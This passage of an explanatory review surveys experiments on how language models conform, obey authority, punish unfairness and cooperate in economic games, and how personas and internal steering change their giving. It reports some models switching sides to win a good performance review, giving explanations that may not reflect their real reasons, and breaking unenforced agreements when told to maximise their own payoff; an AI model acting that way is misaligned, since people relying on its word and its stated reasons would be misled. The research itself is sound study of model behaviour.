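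The effect of dissent is harder to explain. If one of the seven disagrees, the same calculation gives a probability of 88%, so the model should be slightly less willing to follow the rest. But with one dissenter, Mixtral went from never following the majority to always following it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treat a unanimous crowd as a trick and find a divided one more believable. This is possible, since a dissenter is some evidence that people answered independently, but the researchers did not test it.

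Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) also found that dissent affects models differently than it affects people. They gave 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, nine tasks with correct answers, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw seven wrong answers from its peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when prompted to reason step by step first. The models conformed less on the tasks they were better at solving, as informational influence would predict.

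However, the models also reacted to labels that had no bearing on who was likely to be right. The researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled its peers as members of Blue or Green. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the wrong majority was Blue and fell to 4.2% when it was Green. This is therefore much better evidence of a bias than anything in CogMir's herd test. People show a larger version of the same effect. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity was 32% without groups, 58% when the majority came from the person's own group and 8% when it came from another. When the models reasoned step by step, their effect shrank to between one and two percentage points.

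In Asch's experiments, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's group did not change how often the models conformed. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. A model that used the ally's answer as evidence should have conformed less.

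Asch's conformity experiment is probably in language models' training data, so their answers may reflect what its subjects did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this by running the experiment with and without its name in the prompt. When the prompt presented the line task as a routine exercise, three open-weight models almost never followed the wrong majority. When the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the majority 83.3% of the time, while the two Llama models still ignored it. In some of its answers, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct length of the line and then chose the majority's answer. Bose does not claim to know why, but this looks more like imitating an Asch subject than misjudging the lines. When invented symbols replaced the lines, gpt-oss-120B's rate of following the majority under the prompt that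 named Asch fell to 39.2%.

The most recent models also conform, although mostly where the majority's answer is reasonable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence (for example, one containing "______ destruction of the rainforest") and recorded the words it used. Then they asked the model to choose between the word it had used most often and another word, first without mentioning other participants and then after telling it that up to ten participants had all chosen the other word.

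With ten participants, the models' choices shifted toward the majority's word by 49 percentage points if they already used that word regularly, by 30 points if they had never used it but it meant nearly the same as their favourite, and not at all if its meaning was very different. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that shifts toward unused words are closer to normative influence. But a near-synonym is also a good answer to the question, so informational influence could explain these shifts too. Increasing the majority beyond five made little difference, as Asch also found in people.

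In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative influence using a question with no right answer. They asked models to vote in a meeting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that its colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often in a public ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public ballot, but switched sides much more often when also told that the vote would count in its performance review.

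A public ballot tells the voter nothing new about the fruit, so these models were responding to something other than information. Consideration for colleagues doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because a voter who wanted her colleagues to have the fruit they liked would vote for it in secret too. The behaviour also isn't clearly a mistake, since agreeing with colleagues about fruit is an easy way for an agent that wants a good review to get one.

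### Obedience

CogMir's authority test gave the model a junior role, such as a student, and the speaker a senior one, such as the student's teacher. After the model had answered a question, the speaker replied that "as an expert" he could confirm that the answer was B. Most models deferred to the speaker more often than they followed the crowd in the herd test. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' sensitivity to social status. However, the prompt also calls the speaker an expert in the field, and someone indifferent to status would still have a reason to believe an expert. To separate the effects of status and expertise, the researchers would have needed to test a senior speaker with no expertise, or an expert of low rank.

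Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s studied a more serious kind of deference. An experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger, and many obeyed. According to *PAVE* (2026), researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 with GPT-3 and GPT-4, which played the human participants and also gave escalating shocks. Milgram's results are at least as famous as Asch's, so the models may have been reproducing results from their training data, as gpt-oss-120B perhaps did when given Asch's name.

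CogMir classifies the authority effect as prosocial, even though obedience in this experiment harms the stranger. Whether obedience helps anyone depends on what the authority asks for.

### Favours, friends and prices

The Ben Franklin effect is the tendency to like someone more after doing them a favour. The usual explanation is that people adjust their feelings to match their actions. CogMir's test casts the model and a stranger as rivals for a job. The model has an initial liking for the rival, a small favour takes place, and the model rates the rival again. Between 66% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, counted as showing the effect.

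Liu and colleagues' test of the Ben Franklin effect leaves unclear who does the favour. In the main text, the model rates "the favor-giver", so a higher rating would be ordinary gratitude. In one part of the appendix, the model lends the rival a pen, which is the real Ben Franklin set-up. Another part has one sample prompt in which the rival borrows a pen from the model, and a second, spoken by the rival, that gives the favour only as "I" followed by a blank for the action. The list of possible actions includes lending a pen, sharing notes and encouraging a nervous candidate, any of which would make the rival the helper in the second prompt. The published rates could therefore mix gratitude with the Ben Franklin effect, and only the latter would be surprising.

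Another problem is that, according to the main text, the initial liking is set between 1 and 10 but the model gives its second rating between 1 and 11. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have wanted to leave room for a rating of 10 to rise. But a model whose opinion had not changed might convert a 7 on the first scale to its equivalent on the second, about 7.7, and answer 8. The researchers ran a control group without the favour, which would reveal this, but they report only a single rate for each model. They also never gave the model a chance to do another favour, so the test measures what the model says about the rival, not whether it would help him.

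The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality influence one's whole view of a person, such as assuming that someone attractive is also clever. In the sample prompt for this test, a stranger recommends answer B and the model's best friend recommends answer A. Six of the seven models were counted as showing the effect in at least 78% of answers, while Claude 3 Opus was in 4.3%. Believing a friend over a stranger is not the halo effect, and it may be wise, because people usually know more about how reliable their friends are.

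In the test for confirmation bias, the prompt tells the model that it thinks a water cup is worth $1,000, then asks whether $50 or $250 is the right price to pay. The models chose $250, the biased answer, at least 98.9% of the time. The test actually measures anchoring, which means letting an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. But the prompt presents the $1,000 as the model's own opinion, so a model that accepts this premise should choose the price closer to $1,000.

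Bose ran a cleaner test on gpt-oss-120B, using an index where 0 means ignoring a suggested number and 1 means repeating it. People score about 0.5. The model scored exactly 0 on facts it knew and about 0.95 on invented quantities, for which the suggested number was the only information available. Bose points out that relying on the number may be rational in that case.

Liu and colleagues define prosocial biases as those that lead people to act in ways that others see as helpful, cooperative or altruistic. But nobody else gains when a model overvalues a cup or trusts its best friend about a quiz question. Conformity sometimes helps others, as when the public goods player in the first section copied his groupmates and contributed his 20 units. But if they had all recommended keeping the money, a generous player with the same habit would have contributed nothing and left them worse off. Among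 agents, conformity can also spread mistakes through a whole group. Of the five biases classed as prosocial in CogMir, only the Ben Franklin effect is directly connected with kindness, and its test has the most obvious faults.

### Does hallucination make models sociable?

A language model "hallucinates" when it states something false as though it were true, for example by citing a book that does not exist. Liu and colleagues argue that systematic hallucination, which developers usually treat as a defect, is "the fundamental condition" that gives language-model agents social intelligence. They define social intelligence as the ability to get along with others.

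Liu and colleagues start from the idea that human biases mostly come from mental shortcuts. Language models also take a kind of shortcut when they match a question to familiar patterns in text, and this leads to hallucinations. The researchers infer that hallucination in models corresponds to bias in people. They then cite research in which biases help people cooperate and communicate, and conclude that the models' irrational behaviour is a sign of social intelligence.

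The second half of this argument draws on *Better than Rational*, a 1994 paper by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which Liu and colleagues cite for the view that human irrationality is an adaptation to social life. To see how an error can be useful, suppose that cheating a stranger gains someone 1 point today but loses her 10 points later if they meet again. She should be honest whenever the chance of meeting again is above 10%. If she acts as if she will meet everybody again, she will be wrong about most strangers, but she may do better than someone who tries to guess each time and sometimes gets it wrong. Natural selection could favour her mistaken belief because being honest with a stranger she never meets again forgoes only 1 point, much less than she would lose by cheating someone she does meet again.

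This explanation does not carry over easily to language models. The belief survives in people because it helped their ancestors, but a model can acquire it by imitating what people write, whether or not the belief is useful to the model. A bias that helps people in villages might not help an agent that handles one request and never meets the same partner again.

CogMir also contains no experiment that tests the claim by making a model hallucinate more or less and checking whether its social behaviour changes. Its results do allow one rough comparison. Liu and colleagues had 15 copies of a model pass a story along a chain, and human judges found that the meaning was distorted in 45.5% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 9.5% with GPT-4. If a tendency to make things up were the source of social behaviour, GPT-3.5 should have shown more of that behaviour. But GPT-4 followed the crowd on unanswerable questions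 far more often, and it also scored higher on the Ben Franklin test (87.6% against 80.5%). A comparison of two models cannot settle the matter, but this one does not support the claim.

Liu and colleagues also contrast these results with biases unrelated to helping others. One is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of losses on one option the other is due to win. GPT-3.5 showed it in 93.3% of answers, and the other six models never did. In the story test, the models made the story longer as they passed it on, while people usually shorten rumours. The researchers conclude that models resemble people in prosocial biases but not in the others. This conclusion depends on classifying anchoring and trust in friends as prosocial, and on counting the herd results as human-like even though the models resisted a wrong majority much better than people do.

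### Paying to punish unfairness

A better candidate for prosocial irrationality is third-party punishment, in which someone who has lost nothing pays to punish a person who treated someone else unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with 4,068 language-model agents in a game of this kind. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model supplied one agent per human participant, with a prompt describing that participant's age, gender and personality scores.

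In every round, one player divided 30 points with another, and the split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. An observer with 10 points of her own could then pay a set price, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the divider's points to zero. The receiver's points stayed the same either way. The observer played 60 rounds, covering every combination of split and price, with a new pair of players each time. She also rated her feelings before and after each decision.

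The models punished much more than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of doing it divided by the chance of not doing it) were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished a particular split 20% of the time, a model with 11.7 times those odds would punish it about 75% of the time. The reported ratio of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3 does not match the paper's regression coefficient, which implies a ratio in the tens of millions. A coefficient that large usually means the model's choices hardly varied.

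People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 splits, then stayed high and roughly level as the split became more unequal. The models were also less sensitive to the price than people were, although the reasoning models were more sensitive to it than the other two. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more, which no sensible preference would explain.

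The inequity-averse player from the previous section would not behave like this. For an observer with 10 points, the value of punishing under Fehr and Schmidt's formula rises by α/2 with each point that moves from the receiver to the divider, from 15:15 to 20:10. If punishing took more of her points, she would punish only more unequal splits. The models behaved more as if they had a rule that equal splits are acceptable and all others deserve punishment. An α estimated from these choices would probably not predict what the models do in other games.

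Liu, Dai and colleagues argue that something like emotion drives the models' decisions. Agents that reported more negative feelings were more likely to punish, and this correlation was much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19). When the researchers removed the questions about feelings, both people and models punished less. The drop was about the same in o3-mini as in people, and larger in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models.

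This shows that asking about feelings changes what a model does, but it is weak evidence for an inner state that resembles emotion. Once a model has written that it feels very bad about a split, it bases its decision partly on those words, and in human writing outrage usually leads to punishment. To test whether the extra step alone caused the effect in humans, the researchers gave some participants a maths question instead of the question about feelings, and found that it did not. They report no such check for the models.

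The models also had nothing to lose, since their points were only numbers in a prompt. The human participants had little more at stake, because a point was worth 0.01 yuan. Punishment in this game also gives the receiver nothing and destroys at least 15 points, so an observer who cared about the group's total would never punish, even for free. Punishment could only help by making dividers behave better afterwards, and the observer never meets the same divider again.

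## Do language models cooperate when nobody tells them to?

A social dilemma tests whether an agent will give up points to help someone, unlike the punishment experiment, where models gave up points to hurt someone who had been unfair. Models from 2023 and 2024 often gave up points to help without being told to cooperate, but most models that researchers tested in 2026 did not.

Some prompts in these studies give only the rules of the game, while others also tell the agent to earn as many points as it can. An agent that defects after that instruction may just be following it, so its choice is weaker evidence of how it would behave without the instruction.

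### Early models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play against each other and against human-like strategies in games with a limited number of rounds. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. Doing well means earning points, so it isn't evidence of concern for the other player.

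In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) also studied early models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Tewolde and colleagues, the models in that study were especially forgiving compared with people and less inclined to retaliate. A forgiving player keeps cooperating after its partner defects, and loses points by doing so. It might do this out of concern for its partner, but a model that largely ignored its partner's moves would behave the same way. Fontana and colleagues also found that the amount of history in the prompt made little difference, which is weak evidence for the second explanation.

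In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), cooperation rose over the rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. A selfish player could also cooperate in such a game. If her partner will cooperate until she defects and then defect forever, she earns more by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is above 50%, given the payoffs from the first section. A single round, or a game in which retaliation is difficult, is therefore a better test of whether an agent will help at its own expense.

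### Reasoning models and free-riding

Two papers from 2025 linked reasoning models to a decline in cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that these models cooperate less. Its title refers to an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak in which people who decided quickly gave more. That human result has not held up well, so it lends little support to the idea that thinking makes an agent selfish.

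The other paper, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adapted a public goods experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to put into that group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members.

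In one of the two groups, members could then use up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Spending 1 token on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, while spending 1 on a punishment took 3 away. Agents saw what everyone had done in earlier rounds, but the software changed their labels each round so that no one could build a reputation. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

If all seven agents join the same group, each token contributed returns about 0.23 to its contributor and raises the total payoff by 0.6. Ignoring rewards and punishments, an agent should contribute only if its prosociality weight, λ, is above about 1.3. The table shows what the agents did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as free-riding in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

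| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding | Joined the group with sanctions | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | not reported | 92.9% (final rounds) | not reported |
| **Ordinary models** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
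| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. The results are averages of five runs, except those for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort, which come from one run each because those models were expensive.

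The reasoning models behaved differently from one another. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero over the rounds. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode, but it rarely contributed much more than half of its tokens, and its contributions hardly changed from round to round. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish.

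People in the 2006 experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o gave almost no punishments. This is surprising because models punished far more than people did in the third-party punishment experiment. However, observers in that experiment could only punish or do nothing, while these agents could also give rewards.

The difference affected how much the groups earned. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens in all. At high effort, o3-mini's agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round from their contributions if nobody had been punished. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. GPT-4o's agents earned the most of any model, although they contributed five tokens fewer per round than Llama's.

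### Did the cooperative models care about the group?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each agent to explain its choices and had GPT-4o sort the explanations into categories. The four ordinary models cited cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations for contributing, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. Free-riding came up in 28.3% of o1-mini's explanations and almost none of the others'. The researchers conclude that the cooperative models had prosocial motives.

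The same explanations also suggest that the models may not have cooperated for prosocial reasons. The ordinary models mentioned maximising their own payoff 84.5% of the time and moral considerations only 1% of the time. In one example, Llama wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is false if the other agents do not react, because each token it contributes returns only 0.23. Contributing might raise its payoff if it attracted rewards, which Llama also mentioned. Llama may have contributed out of a mistaken belief or in the hope of a reward. In either case, it would count as prosocially irrational only in the loose sense that it helped the others. A model's explanation may also not describe what led to its choice.

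A further test varied the multiplier. At 2.5, an agent needs a λ above 0.43 to find contributing worthwhile, but at 1.2, where contributing does much less for the group, it needs a λ above about 4.1. Llama contributed between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens in all three versions. Either it puts a very large weight on the group's total, or it follows a rule such as "contribute nearly everything" without weighing its own loss against the group's gain.

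o1-mini did not respond to the multiplier as expected either. Its contributions fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 when the multiplier rose to 2.5, although each token then benefited the group more and cost the contributor less. Each variation had only one run, so the fall may be partly due to chance. Still, neither model behaved like Andreoni and Miller's students, who gave more when their gifts were worth more to the recipient.

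### Newer models in a single round

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested six language-model agents in one-round games as a baseline for their study of added rules, such as repetition and contracts, that can make cooperation pay. The games were the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a three-player public goods game, a version of the trust game in which both players choose at once, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Both would do well by naming 5, but each gains by naming a number just below the other's, so players who follow this reasoning both end up naming 2.

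Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected in all four games, usually 100% of the time. GPT-4o, a much older model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates, the average score was 0.07. GPT-4o scored −0.13, which is worse than if everyone had defected, because the other models defected when it cooperated.

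Gemini 3 Flash defected both when it reasoned and when it was instructed to answer without reasoning. Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the failure to cooperate is no longer confined to reasoning models.

However, their prompt told every agent to maximise its own total points. They chose this wording deliberately, because a game is a true dilemma only if its payoffs include everything the players care about. An agent that defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is following this instruction correctly. The result is therefore good evidence that newer models can find the selfish choice, but we can infer little from it about what they would do without the instruction.

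Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which has no benefit in such a game. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation was therefore a mistake that happened to help the other player, which makes its cooperation look less like kindness.

### Estimating λ when the prompt gives no goal

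Huang and colleagues came closer to testing models without telling them whose payoff matters. They gave five models short stories about business and AI safety, each with listed payoffs, and estimated λ from the models' choices. In one story, two retail chains each decide whether to "Engage" with staff and customers who are worried about AI or to "Impose" it. Each chain gets 5 points if both engage and 0 if both impose. If only one imposes, it gets 9 and the other loses 5. A player with a λ above 1.25 would engage whatever the other chain did.

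The stories included prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice even for a selfish player if the other player cooperates, but it earns less than defecting if the other does not. The researchers scaled the payoffs so that the largest number in each game was 1. They then used the logit model to estimate λ and the noise parameter, γ, assuming that both stay the same across all of a language model's games.

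| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval for λ | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | at least 4.1 | 3.28 to 10 (the highest value tried) | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0 to 0.36 | 4.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 7.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 to 0.20 | 9.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 to 0 | 2.30 |

The interval for GPT-5.4 Mini looks implausibly narrow because Huang and colleagues did not allow λ to be negative. A negative λ fit the model's choices better, which would mean the model gave up some of its own points to lower the total.

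The estimate for GPT-4o is much less certain than the others, because γ is so low that many of its choices look like noise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a λ of 4.1 with a γ of 0.5 predicts that it would cooperate about 63% of the time, and so does a λ of 10 with a γ of about 0.17. Raising the limit on λ from 10 to 20 did not make the estimate more certain, because the upper end of the interval rose to 20 as well.

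GPT-4o's high λ could also come from the wording of the stories. "Engage" sounds kinder than "Impose", and another story offers a choice between enforcing safeguards and relaxing them. A model that often picked the more responsible-sounding option and ignored the numbers would seem to have a high λ and a low γ. Repeating the games with neutral or swapped labels would show how much the estimate depends on the wording.

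The low estimates for the newer models are more precise, but they may not measure how prosocial these models are. The researchers listed the payoffs partly to steer the models towards rational behaviour. In a sample prompt, the model advises a user who leads trust and safety at one of the competing companies. A good adviser might recommend the option that earns the client the most points even if she would like both companies to prosper. A λ near zero could therefore mean that the model is serving the user's interests, as many developers want.

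### Is there really a decline?

Tewolde et al. and Huang et al. each tested only one older model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was unusually cooperative or noisy for its time, the apparent decline across generations would be exaggerated. The contributions of Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 in the public goods game suggest that it wasn't the only cooperative model of its time, but that game allowed rewards and punishments. Zhijing Jin is also an author of all three papers, so they are less independent than papers from three separate groups would be.

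*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers and generations have become alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. Cooperation most likely declined in the models in the other studies, but this may not be true of every developer's models. The models in the table, including GPT-5.4, date from May 2026 or earlier, so the estimates may not hold for later ones.

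### Four explanations

The 2025 papers suggest that longer reasoning leads models to defect. A model that works through the payoffs will find that defecting earns more, and o1-mini often gave this reason in its explanations. But o1-mini and Llama also differ in developer, size and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash provides a better comparison because it played both with and without reasoning. It defected in both cases, so models can defect without lengthy reasoning.

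However, Gemini's result does not rule out an effect of reasoning. The instruction to maximise points may have pushed cooperation to zero in both conditions, so reasoning could not have reduced it further. A better test would use a model that sometimes cooperates without reasoning, give it no goal, and change only whether it reasons before answering.

Training could have the same effect even when a model does not reason at length before choosing. Developers train models on tasks such as maths and programming by scoring their answers and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn from this to maximise any number that looks like a score. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all models, including those that do not reason at length, on reasoning that earlier models wrote. This would explain why Gemini defects without reasoning. Researchers could test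 both ideas by giving the same games to versions of one model saved before and after each stage of training.

Models may also recognise the games. Even when the actions were called only "A0" and "A1", Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it was playing "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma", a game in which the textbook rational choice is to defect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the words "public goods game" in their main prompt. When they described the same game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% in a single run.

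The new description hid the name, but it also told the agents that their success depended on how well their group collaborated, which may have encouraged them to contribute. Recognising an experiment doesn't by itself determine what a model will do, because its training data probably includes both experiments in which people cooperated and proofs that they should not. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed a wrong majority when the prompt named Asch, so recognition can lead a model to copy the human subjects.

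Changing the payoffs would show whether a model calculates its choice or recognizes the game. A researcher could keep the familiar story and wording of the prisoner's dilemma but give a lone cooperator 2 points and a lone defector 1, so that cooperating would score more whatever the other player did. A model that works out the payoffs would cooperate, while one that relies on the textbook answer would still defect.

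The remaining explanation is that newer models read a list of payoffs as an instruction to win, even when no goal is stated. The prompts in the public goods game asked the agents to reason deeply about "the best strategy" and showed each agent its total earnings, and the example of an agent's history included its rank. A model that is good at guessing what a user wants might reasonably conclude that it should earn as much as possible.

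Huang and colleagues have the best evidence for this. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players also chose how much effort to make, they scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it achieved the best result for both players together. With no goal, GPT-4o scored 44 and the four newer models scored between 0 and 2. All five scored 0 when told to maximise their own payoff. Without a goal, then, the newer models acted almost exactly as if they had been told to be selfish, while GPT-4o did not. Training on scored tasks could itself have caused this, so the two explanations are compatible.

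The same models cooperated far more in another condition, where they first negotiated an agreement that nobody would enforce. With no instruction about whose payoff to maximise, the five models scored 89 on average, up from 9 without an agreement. A purely selfish player would break such an agreement, because it doesn't change the payoffs. When Huang and colleagues told the models to maximise their own payoff, most broke the agreement, and the average score was only 10.

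The models might have kept the agreement because they put some value on keeping promises, which a λ of zero leaves out. But a sample prompt also included the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", so they may have been following the clearest instruction they had. Removing that sentence but keeping the agreement would help distinguish between these two explanations.

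## Can prompts or internal steering make an agent prosocial?

A developer who wants a more generous agent can change its prompt or use steering, which means changing the numbers inside the model while it reads. Unlike prompting, steering requires access to the model's internal computations, so outside researchers can usually steer only models that they can download. Both methods can greatly change how much an agent gives, but it is harder to show that they make the agent care about other people's payoffs.

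### Giving the agent a character

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested personas on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They wrote three descriptions for each of four characters: altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive. One altruistic agent was a "selfless philanthropist", and one competitive agent was a "ruthless equities trader". None of the descriptions mentioned a game or its payoffs. A control group received a neutral description or none.

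Each agent played the dictator game and several six-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the dilemmas, one partner program always cooperated, one always defected, and two copied the agent's previous move, with one opening by cooperating and the other by defecting. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the dilemmas and how generous they were as dictators, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Generosity in the dictator game |
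|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 0.38 |
| Control | 56% | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 41% | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 34% | 0.03 |

The personas ranked in the same order in both games. Altruistic agents were more than twice as generous as the control group in the dictator game, but cooperated only 11 percentage points more often in the dilemmas.

Every agent was instructed to earn money and to act consistently with its role. Altruistic agents gave money away despite the first instruction, but the second more or less called for it. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could work out what a philanthropist would do in a game that the role description never mentioned, which is closer to following an instruction well than to having a social preference.

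The same description could also produce different behaviour after a model update. With the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, altruistic agents cooperated at least 75% of the time even with a partner that always defected. Agents using the two earlier versions cooperated noticeably less with uncooperative partners. In these dilemmas, two cooperators got $5 each, two defectors got $3 each, and a lone defector got $7 while the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating with a defector costs $3 and raises the total by only $1, so it is worthwhile only if a player's prosociality weight, λ, is above 3.

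### Does it help to think about the other player?

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, combined personas with theory of mind. They told the proposer and the responder in an ultimatum game to be greedy, fair or selfless, and tried all nine pairings. Some agents answered at once and some reasoned step by step. Others first wrote down their own beliefs, desires and intentions, or the other player's, or both. Six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, played 2,700 games in all. The players had five rounds to agree on how to split $10 and got nothing if they failed, whereas in the usual game the first refusal ends the bargaining.

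The agents usually chose a strategy that matched their role. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening offer in 896 of 899 games, fair proposers chose a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899. But greedy proposers ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% that Yadav and colleagues had set as the minimum a greedy person would ask for. The researchers suspect that developers' training makes models too cooperative to play extreme characters.

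This is possible, but the responders could refuse and wait for a better offer, so the final split also depended on them. The researchers estimated the 70% figure from earlier experiments with people who had not been told to be greedy.

The evidence that theory of mind helped is weak. Proposers who thought about the other player came closer to the expected offers than those who reasoned step by step, by 0.16 on the researchers' measure of deviation, but proposers who did not reason at all came closer by nearly as much (0.14). Responders did seem to benefit from thinking about both players when they accepted offers. However, when Yadav and colleagues allowed for similarities between games with the same set-up, most of the effects of reasoning did not hold up, though the effects of the roles largely did.

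Telling agents to be selfless did not always help them as a pair. Two fair agents reached a deal in every game and two greedy agents in 93.7% of games, but two selfless agents did so less often than either. A selfless responder might refuse an offer because it was too favourable to itself, and after five rounds without a deal, both players got nothing. A player with a positive λ would never refuse, because refusing in the last round destroys $10. The model seems to have treated "selfless" as an instruction to take less for itself rather than to get more for the group.

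### Finding the difference inside the model

A persona experiment shows that a word in the prompt changes the model's choices, but it doesn't show how. To find out, Zhang and colleagues studied the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose average gift in the dictator game was 27 percentage points lower under a selfish persona than under a generous one.

Llama processes text in 32 layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. A number in the list rarely means anything on its own, because the model represents each concept with many numbers, which it also uses for other concepts.

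A sparse autoencoder is a second network that makes this list easier to interpret. Researchers train it to represent the activations as a combination of "features" from a dictionary, and then to rebuild the original list from those features as accurately as it can. Each feature has a direction, which is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, and a strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because only a few features are active at once, which pushes each feature towards representing something specific, such as equal division or regret. The dictionary that Zhang and colleagues used has about 262,000 features for each layer, or roughly 8.4 million in total.

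To find the features involved in giving, they ran the model on two prompts that were identical except for the words "generous" and "selfish". They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and subtracted one list from the other. If δ is this difference and d is the direction of a feature, the feature's score is:

A = δ · d

The score is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. It is large and positive if the change from selfish to generous points along the feature's direction, large and negative if it points the opposite way, and near zero if the change is mostly unrelated to the feature. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the amount of money or the wording, such as "egoistic" for "selfish". They kept only the features whose scores were large and had the same sign every time.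 From these they took the 2,048 with the highest scores, about one in every 4,000 features in the dictionary.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these features influence generous choices or only accompany them. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the strengths of the chosen features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. The text still described a generous person, so any fall in giving must have come from the features. Giving moved strongly towards the selfish level, and the opposite replacement raised giving under the selfish prompt.

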